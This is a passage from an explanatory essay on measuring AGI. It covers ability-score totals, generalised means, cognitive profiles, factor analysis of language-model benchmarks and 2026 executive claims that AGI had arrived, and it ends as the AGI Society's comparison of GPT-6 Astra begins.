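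Copying also makes inefficient learning less of a disadvantage for a machine than for a person. If a developer trains B once on ten million examples and then sells a million copies, that is ten training examples per copy, as few as A needed. C, which scores zero under Chollet's formula, is the most useful of the three on its first day because it already knows how to do the job.

Learning efficiency matters when the task changes or when examples are scarce. If a government rewrites its tax code, there may be only fifty decided cases to learn from in the first year. A might cope with fifty, but B would need far more cases than exist, and C would keep applying the old law until its developers rebuilt it. An employer who wants someone to take on unfamiliar work, or a forecaster who wants to know whether AI could do research in a new field, should therefore look for evidence of learning. Testing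 for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which emphasizes the speed of learning, also requires this evidence.

Neither measure is enough if the systems differ in how good they eventually become. Suppose one system learns to read a new type of scan from ten examples but never reads more than 60% of scans correctly, while another needs ten million examples and reaches 95%. Chollet would compare their efficiency only if both could reach the required accuracy. A hospital that needs 90% should choose the slower learner, provided ten million examples exist.

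## How should scores on different abilities be combined?

A hospital that buys a system to read scans can test that ability alone. A claim that a system is AGI covers many abilities, so testing it requires a list of them and a rule for combining the results. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took their list from psychology and used the simplest rule, adding up scores of up to ten points for each ability. They informally define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. A system meets this standard when it scores 100%.

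### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. For over a century, psychologists have given people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at continuing number series are usually good at completing patterns too, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory sorts abilities into three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

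*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and explains that the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues drops six physical or sensory ones. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They also changed some of the remaining abilities. For example, they split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and they included reaction time and moving a mouse pointer in their speed tests.

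| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
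| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. In auditory processing, transcribing speech is worth four points and the quality of the system's own voice is worth three. Rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart are worth one each. GPT-5 got all four points for transcription, two for its voice and none for the other three. In memory retrieval, it got four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

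The definition describes tasks rather than fixing a set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and a system can't pass just by solving the printed examples. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, but two graders can give the same system different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming a precise human reference group, but objects that it doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing an ability.

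Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. GPT-5 averages 63% over the nine abilities other than memory storage. If storage counted for half of the total, its total score would be 32%. They also acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. This standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, since a lawyer who has forgotten how to integrate would score below 100%.

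As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A 2026 model with better memory or vision could have a very different profile.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

GPT-5 earns more than half of the total points even though it scores zero on storing new memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up points lets strengths hide gaps like this one. He thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area. Hendrycks and colleagues had also warned that a system could score 90% on their own total and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total, while Fourati changes how the total is calculated.

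He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

generalised mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, it gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. Low scores dominate this average because a score of 0.1 enters it as 10, while a score of 0.9 enters it as about 1.1. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

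Fourati considers the arithmetic mean too lenient and the harmonic mean too harsh, so he averages over the range between them:

area measure = ½ × ∫ (generalised mean) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

One system could score 0.5 on all ten abilities, while another could score 0.9 on five and 0.1 on the other five.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
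| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Area measure | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Which mean is right depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose each score is the chance of success when a task needs that ability. If every task needs just one ability, and all ten are needed equally often, both systems succeed half the time, so the arithmetic mean describes them correctly. If every task needs two abilities chosen at random and fails when either fails, the even system succeeds on 25% of tasks and the uneven one on about 23%. If every task needs all ten, the even system succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the uneven one about once in 170,000. The geometric mean ranks systems correctly for tasks that need all ten, because the chance of success is the product of the scores.

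The harmonic mean is right if the scores are speeds. Suppose a job has ten parts, each of which takes a person an hour and uses a different ability, and a score of 0.5 means working at half the person's speed. The even system finishes in 20 hours. The uneven system takes about 56 hours, including 50 on its five weak parts, so its overall speed is 0.18 of the person's.

Real jobs mix these cases, which is a reason to look at several means, but it doesn't justify giving every exponent from −1 to 1 the same weight, as the area measure does. A tester who knew how often jobs combined abilities could work out the success rate directly.

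### How much should a zero cost?

Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5's score falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and roughly zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. On the area measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from totals of 58% and 27%.

Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however high the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, and the 16% depends on that choice. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. (Even the millionth is ambiguous. The paper puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where this floor would give about 10%. The published 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1.)

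The data are far too coarse to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth. Hendrycks and colleagues score in whole points and describe GPT-5's memory storage as "near 0%", so a zero in their table may mean that an ability is weak rather than completely absent.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, at 61%, but by his formula its area measure is about 55%, more than double GPT-5's. This makes sense if memory was limiting all the other abilities. But the formula would give the same increase for any ability that rose from 0% to 30%, including hearing.

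A blind person with perfect scores on the other nine abilities would get about 38% on the area measure, while someone who scored 40% on everything, including reading and reasoning, would get 40%. It is very hard to accept that the blind person is less generally intelligent than someone who does poorly at everything, even though Fourati cites research that links extreme imbalance between abilities to impairment in people and a blind person does need other ways of doing some tasks.

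The same problem occurs within abilities. Fourati recalculates some of the ten scores with a geometric mean and concludes that even 24% is optimistic. GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to 1.4% because the model got zero on speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement, even though it got full marks for transcribing speech. Most people would say that a system that can transcribe a lecture hears fairly well. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, largely because the model got zero on a one-point test of adapting to unstated rules.

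Fourati supports the 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit. Claude Opus 5 has since solved most of these puzzles, but that doesn't show how good its memory or hearing is.

### When does a weakness block other abilities?

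Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine that is limited by its weakest parts. The comparison fits tasks that need several abilities to work together. To understand a film, a system needs vision, hearing and working memory, and good hearing can't make up for failing to follow the pictures. But GPT-5's score of zero for musical judgement doesn't make it worse at algebra. A weakness matters in proportion to the number of tasks that require the ability and can't be done another way.

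By this standard, memory storage is one of the worst abilities to lack, since most jobs last longer than a day. The office system that forgets overnight can still draft a contract well on Tuesday, but it can't follow the instructions the client gave on Monday.

Tools can sometimes make up for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a model may compensate for poor long-term memory by holding large amounts of text in working memory. This can be enough for a task that lasts an afternoon. But if the office system takes 20 pages of notes a day, it will have 5,000 pages after 250 working days. It can read them all every morning, which is slow and expensive, or rely on a summary that it wrote before anyone knew which details would matter.

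The paper's other example is a search tool that corrects for made-up facts. Search works well for a question about Napoleon because someone has already written down the answer. It can't retrieve a remark a client made last month unless the system saved it.

Dismissing every workaround seems too strict, since we accept that people with poor memories keep diaries. A tester can give the system its tools and check whether it still does the job after a month, and at what cost. If it does, the weakness no longer blocks that job. The low memory score would still be useful, because the system may fail at the same job without the tool, or at a job the tool wasn't designed for.

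### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues report a separate percentile for each of ten faculties. They don't calculate a total, so they don't have to choose a mean across abilities. Their paper builds on Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and criticises existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

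Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Problem solving and social cognition are composites that use several of the others together. Testing the composites partly addresses Fourati's worry, because testers can see directly whether a system combines its abilities, without inferring it from separate scores.

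Percentiles also make scores on different tests comparable. Suppose a system gets 70% of the questions right on both a memory test and a reasoning test. If 80% of the human sample score lower on the memory test but only 30% score lower on the reasoning test, the system is at the 80th percentile for memory and the 30th for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues limit the sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education because real work relies on knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling.

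Each task should be private and isolate one faculty as far as possible. The tasks for a faculty should range from easy to hard for people and vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. The final profile should show how uncertain each percentile is, partly because a system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

Scores still have to be combined within each faculty, because each one contains many abilities. Perception, for example, includes vision and hearing, and a system could be excellent at one and very poor at the other. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task scores or using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a test-taker gets right and how hard those questions are. If the scores are added up, a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another in the same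 faculty, just as it can across abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems partly because companies often don't disclose how a product works and its parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product people use. They add that the human brain has modules too. But a tool can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

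In their announcement of the framework, Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarcest for five of its ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Many of the good tests for the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

### Tests since March 2026

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five faculties. *Turn Bench*, a test of executive functions, won one of the prizes. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its creators, describes a game in which the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. A Claude Haiku model wrote that building a farm had been a critical mistake, because the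 farm could no longer be ready in time, but kept building it.

In another game, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking worse ones, and by then the rules had reversed. All five human testers found the games easy. Five people aren't a representative sample, so the results can be used to identify a failure but not to calculate a percentile.

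In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched another test, Humanity's First Exam. It checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that its 544 prompts cover 20 basic capabilities, such as counting blocks on a table or reading a sign. The prompts form 136 families, each with one question and three variations. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

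Consistency is a demanding standard because a model that answers each prompt correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four prompts in a family right only about 92% of the time. An average over single prompts would hide most of this unreliability, much as an average over abilities hides a gap. But 92.4% is still a share of questions and doesn't show where a model ranks among people, so it can't be placed on Burnell and colleagues' profile.

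### Are human abilities the right list for machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Researchers who accept the same psychological theory still choose different abilities to measure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, averages quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, adds a score for sensing and movement, and measures memory and speed separately. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, GPT-5 averages about 78% on the four abilities closest to those kinds of reasoning (mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, and reading and writing), compared with 57% on all ten.

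*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues that a system without sensory and motor abilities lacks the full human range, since human thought is rooted in perception and action. People may come to think this way, but someone who becomes paralysed can still reason. Burnell and colleagues take a middle position, including control of a body under generation but omitting touch and smell from the detailed list because it's unclear how much these matter for intelligence.

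Hendrycks and colleagues also count speed as a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it also depends on hardware and the network. Without speed, GPT-5's average under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring would rise to 60%.

The two groups' treatment of memory shows a deeper disagreement about what to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a machine has the abilities that underlie human performance, so they score working memory, storage and retrieval separately and distrust workarounds. Burnell and colleagues think the division between short-term and long-term memory is specific to the human brain, so they measure only how much information a system keeps, for how long and how accurately. A notebook that worked well enough could therefore raise a system's memory score in their framework, while Hendrycks and colleagues might consider it a workaround.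 Burnell and colleagues' approach seems better for testing what a system can do, provided the test lasts long enough to reveal any problems with the notebook.

A list of human abilities can also miss those that all healthy people share. Psychologists find abilities by looking at how people differ, and a test that everybody passes shows no differences. Asking two adults to count a few blocks on a table would reveal almost nothing about how they differ, but the same task can separate a reliable machine from an unreliable one. The list may also omit abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and taking in text directly without seeing it. They call their list a starting point.

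Fourati answers that his formula works with any list. He also applied it to 17 benchmarks for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found weaknesses that the average hid. But he accepts that a score is only as good as the tests behind it, which need to cover every essential ability.

The co-creator of *Turn Bench* finds it strange to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all, and adds that decades of research link human test scores to success at work, but little research does so for models. Burnell and colleagues also say that this link still needs evidence for models. Testers could look for it by giving systems with similar ability profiles the same month of work. If the results differed widely, the list of abilities would be missing something the work required, even if it described people very well.

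## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

A tester could replace a profile of ten abilities with a single number if the abilities always rose and fell together. In people they largely do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even in different subjects. He explained the pattern with one hidden quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence.

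### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests and works back to a common cause that could have produced them. In the simplest version,

score on a test = loading × g + whatever is specific to that test

Scores and g are both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so a test's loading is its correlation with g. If the tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings.

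Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and picture puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and picture puzzles at 0.42. The square of vocabulary's loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles. Each squared loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. In real human data the average is usually 40% to 50%. One factor will fit almost any three positive correlations. With more tests, one factor may not fit, and researchers then add factors that only some of the tests share.

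*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts education, health and performance at work. But it distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, such as a single capacity in the brain, and only the statistical summary is well established.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how correlations between test scores could arise without a single cause. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 50 of them, two tests would share about 25 skills, and their scores would have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a g about as strong as the one found in real people's scores, even though nobody in this example has a general ability.

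Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of what a culture currently values. Schoolchildren who pass calculus can do something almost no one could do a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

### Differences within a population

*A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) describes Spearman's g as a factor that explains most of the variance within a population. This means g can't show how general any one member is. If everyone in a town had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, even though each person could cook, read and argue about politics. Pocket calculators that differed in accuracy would produce a very strong g on ten arithmetic tests, even though every one of them is narrow. The generality metric of Hernández-Orallo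 and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs only one individual's results.

Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal to use "artificial general intelligence" for the pattern of positive correlations between test scores instead of a level of ability. A group of models could then show AGI while failing most of their tests. This usage is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence", but the correlations don't show whether a system matches people.

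### One factor in language models

Several researchers have treated language models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Ilić and Gignac used data from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a later version of the leaderboard and looked at individual tasks within one benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used scores published by the company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected results for 39 models from developers' reports and other evaluations, but only 19 had scores on all five of his core tests.

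| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One, for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the shared variance | Four, the largest with 16% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | None confirmed |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Kearns's figure leaves out variance specific to one test. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance of any kind, and this tends to give higher figures. If five tests each had a correlation of 0.5 with every other test, a common factor would account for 50% of the variance and the first principal component for 60%.

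Still, the common factor is clearly stronger in models than in people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, and some extra overlap between two knowledge tests. The exception is a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which Kearns summarises. It found three correlated factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.

Ilić and Gignac suggest some mundane reasons why the correlations are higher in models than in people. Models don't get tired or anxious, and their tests had a median of 300 questions, so random error lowered the correlations much less than it does in people. The tests were also rather similar. None involved spatial ability, and scores on US history and European history had a correlation of 0.97. The average correlation was 0.73 across all twelve tests and 0.63 across the six shortest, but even 0.63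 is higher than the average in people.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has been weakening. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on his five tests. Among seven released in the following six months, it accounted for 77%. He thinks developers had begun to specialise. The older tests may instead have become too easy, because scores bunched near the top differ mostly by chance. Seven models are too few to tell. The share fell further, to 64%, on four tests, but that figure is based on only four models.

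He also subtracts the first component from the scores and correlates what remains. These correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and he concludes that models partly trade one skill for another. But the subtraction itself produces the negative average. The first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so a model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If they all vary by the same amount, their average correlation has to be −0.25, whether or not models trade skills. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53).

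### Size, data and methods

A strong common factor could arise simply because some models are bigger than others. A company that can afford a larger model usually buys more training data of every kind, so the model improves at both law and chemistry even if the two don't rely on a common ability.

Kearns thinks the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. When he controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the average correlation between his tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. His own statistical model of the scores, which includes size, has no single dominant factor. Its three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

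However, the factor broke up even without information about size. Kearns also changed the scale of the scores, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%, and this change alone produced almost the same three factors. These factors can correlate with one another, so some general tendency may remain in those correlations. Size accounted for just under half of the variation in the original dominant factor and, by Ilić and Gignac's estimate, only about a quarter of the variation in theirs.

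Kearns's prediction test also suggests that the scores have something in common besides the effect of model size. He hid one of the 19 tests at a time and predicted the best models' results on it. His average squared error was 3.56 when he predicted from the number of parameters. It fell to 1.16 when he used capabilities that his method estimated from the other 18 tests, and to 1.47 when he estimated them with an older method based on principal components.

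Release date is another shared cause of the scores, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%.

Neither correction accounts for training data or methods. Most developers train similar designs on overlapping collections of web text and tune their models for the same benchmarks. Many public models are also modified copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them, largely because they were too similar to count separately. Any of these similarities could make scores rise together without a single underlying ability, much as in Thomson's example. But such an ability could still exist, since a developer's better data might raise scores by improving something general.

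### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI makes practical use of these correlations. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number for capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

and Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This is similar to item-response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

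Suppose a model has a capability of 2 and both slopes are 1. Its predicted score is 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and 27% on one with a difficulty of 3. The method can compare models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the two benchmarks. This is useful for tracking progress over several years, because developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark once it becomes too easy.

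The index doesn't show which abilities a model is strong or weak in. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a visual one both have a difficulty of 3. Model A scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second, and model B does the reverse. If these were the only results, both models would get a capability of 3 and a predicted score of 50% on each benchmark, which is off by 30 percentage points in all four cases. The index also can't reflect an ability that no benchmark tests. Its scale has no reference point for human performance, so a rising number shows that models are improving but not how close they are to people.

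### Weaknesses that all models share

A single factor can explain all the differences between models' scores even when the models are jagged, meaning that their abilities are uneven by human standards. Suppose ten models score from 50% to 95% in mathematics, and each scores a tenth as much on a task with pictures. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the variation, but no model scores above 10% on the picture task. If all ten scored zero on it, the analysis would have to leave the task out, because it would show no differences between models.

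Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses with three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, tokens are hidden in boxes, and players have to find them without reopening boxes they know are empty. Eleven people, playing from memory, scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. The ten models, all from 2025, could see every earlier move, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture. Unlike the people, whose main difficulty was remembering the moves, the models struggled to use information they could already see.

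Another test was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Reasoning tests of this kind are among the strongest indicators of g in people. Among the models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the common factor in models isn't the same as human g.

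### The case against a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to count or weight them, so for any formula that scores a system's intelligence, another equally plausible one will give a very different score.

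They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They think it is unfair to treat the human mix of strengths and weaknesses as the standard. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans fail in the deep sea, so people would also look error-prone by a dolphin's standard.

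Some of their examples of AI failure come from older systems. The remark that chatbots struggle to count comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who was writing about systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Everyday visual scenes are another of their examples. The box test run by Haznitrama and colleagues uses far simpler pictures. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on its easy picture version but averaged only 0.79 on the hard one, with large differences between runs. Manual dexterity, a further example, depends on a robot's body as well as its software, and many definitions of AGI exclude it.

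Their most detailed example concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers showed between 2014 and 2018 that changes invisible to people could make a classifier give the wrong label. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the classifiers responded consistently to features that people can't see, and that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a system over one silly mistake, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system still needs to know how often it makes such mistakes and whether anyone would notice.

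They apply the same rule to successes, so a language model's above-average score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broader abilities.

The strong common factor among language models can be used to rank them against one another, but not to place a model, a person and an octopus on the same scale. It therefore doesn't answer the objection that a single number loses a lot of information when abilities are weakly correlated.

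### The case that generality is real

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the concept in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but humans have designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Like the Moon landing in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument, this suggests an ability that works far beyond the problems that shaped it.

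Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim this ability is unlimited, and they admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. They also can't specify how to count environments or challenges. They advise asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice memorises the route to each shop in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to a new address, avoid traffic, or plan the streets of another town. A mind with more of Beth's kind of knowledge is more general.

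Deep Blue could play only chess, but the methods behind AlphaGo were later used to master chess and Atari games as well as Go. This shows that some learning methods are more general than others, even though a program trained only on Go still can't play chess.

Krakauer argues that human abilities expanded greatly over the last 50,000 years because people accumulated tools, such as writing and mathematics, and not because their brains improved. Nobody designs a submarine alone from first principles. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because a mouse with access to a library still wouldn't design a submarine.

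The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that generality comes in degrees, and that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Deep Blue could outrank an ordinary person only if chess made up an absurdly large share of the total score. A person and a 2026 language model are much harder to compare, because each is far ahead on many tasks and modest changes in how much each task counts could reverse their order. It seems that generality is real and that some pairs of minds have no definite ranking.

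### What would settle it?

More correlations between public benchmarks won't help much, because a shared ability and shared training would produce the same pattern. Training experiments could distinguish the two explanations. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on difficult mathematics and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and then test both on legal drafting, picture puzzles and planning. If the copy trained on mathematics did better on all of these, that would be evidence for a general ability that training can strengthen. If it did better only in subjects close to mathematics, such as physics and accounting, the common factor would look more like a set of separate skills that developers happen to train together.

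The two sides make different predictions about jaggedness in future models. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, strange errors should persist even in very capable systems, because the underlying process is so unlike human thought. If improvement mostly comes from something general, the gaps should close without a separate effort for each. Haznitrama and colleagues have a small piece of evidence for the second view. They compared which versions of their tests were hard for each model with which were hard for people. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the correlations with the human order were 0.79 and 0.72, about as high as between one person and another. For the other eight models, they were near zero or negative.

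## Do the strongest systems of 2026 count as AGI?

Several technology executives claimed in 2026 that AGI had arrived, usually without explaining what they meant by it.

### The claims

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "we've achieved AGI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) pointed to recent research papers that contradicted his claim. According to R&D World, Huang was using a modest definition of AGI, an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

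An agent could meet this definition through luck. If a million agents each launch an app, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The winner might be no more capable than the others, and it would only need to make apps.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the spring that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years, in the form of a jagged system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026), and he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He was firmer in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery: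 "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. Huang's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make his claim false. OpenAI's launch posts didn't use the term AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

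On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the 19th century. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name a model or give specific evidence. Even if other mathematicians confirm the proof, it is evidence of very high output quality in only one domain. On 1 December, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known to humanity, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports, but he talked about science and engineering rather than AGI.

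### Astra against the proposed tests

Neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition or a test, so the AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. It published the comparison on 10 September.

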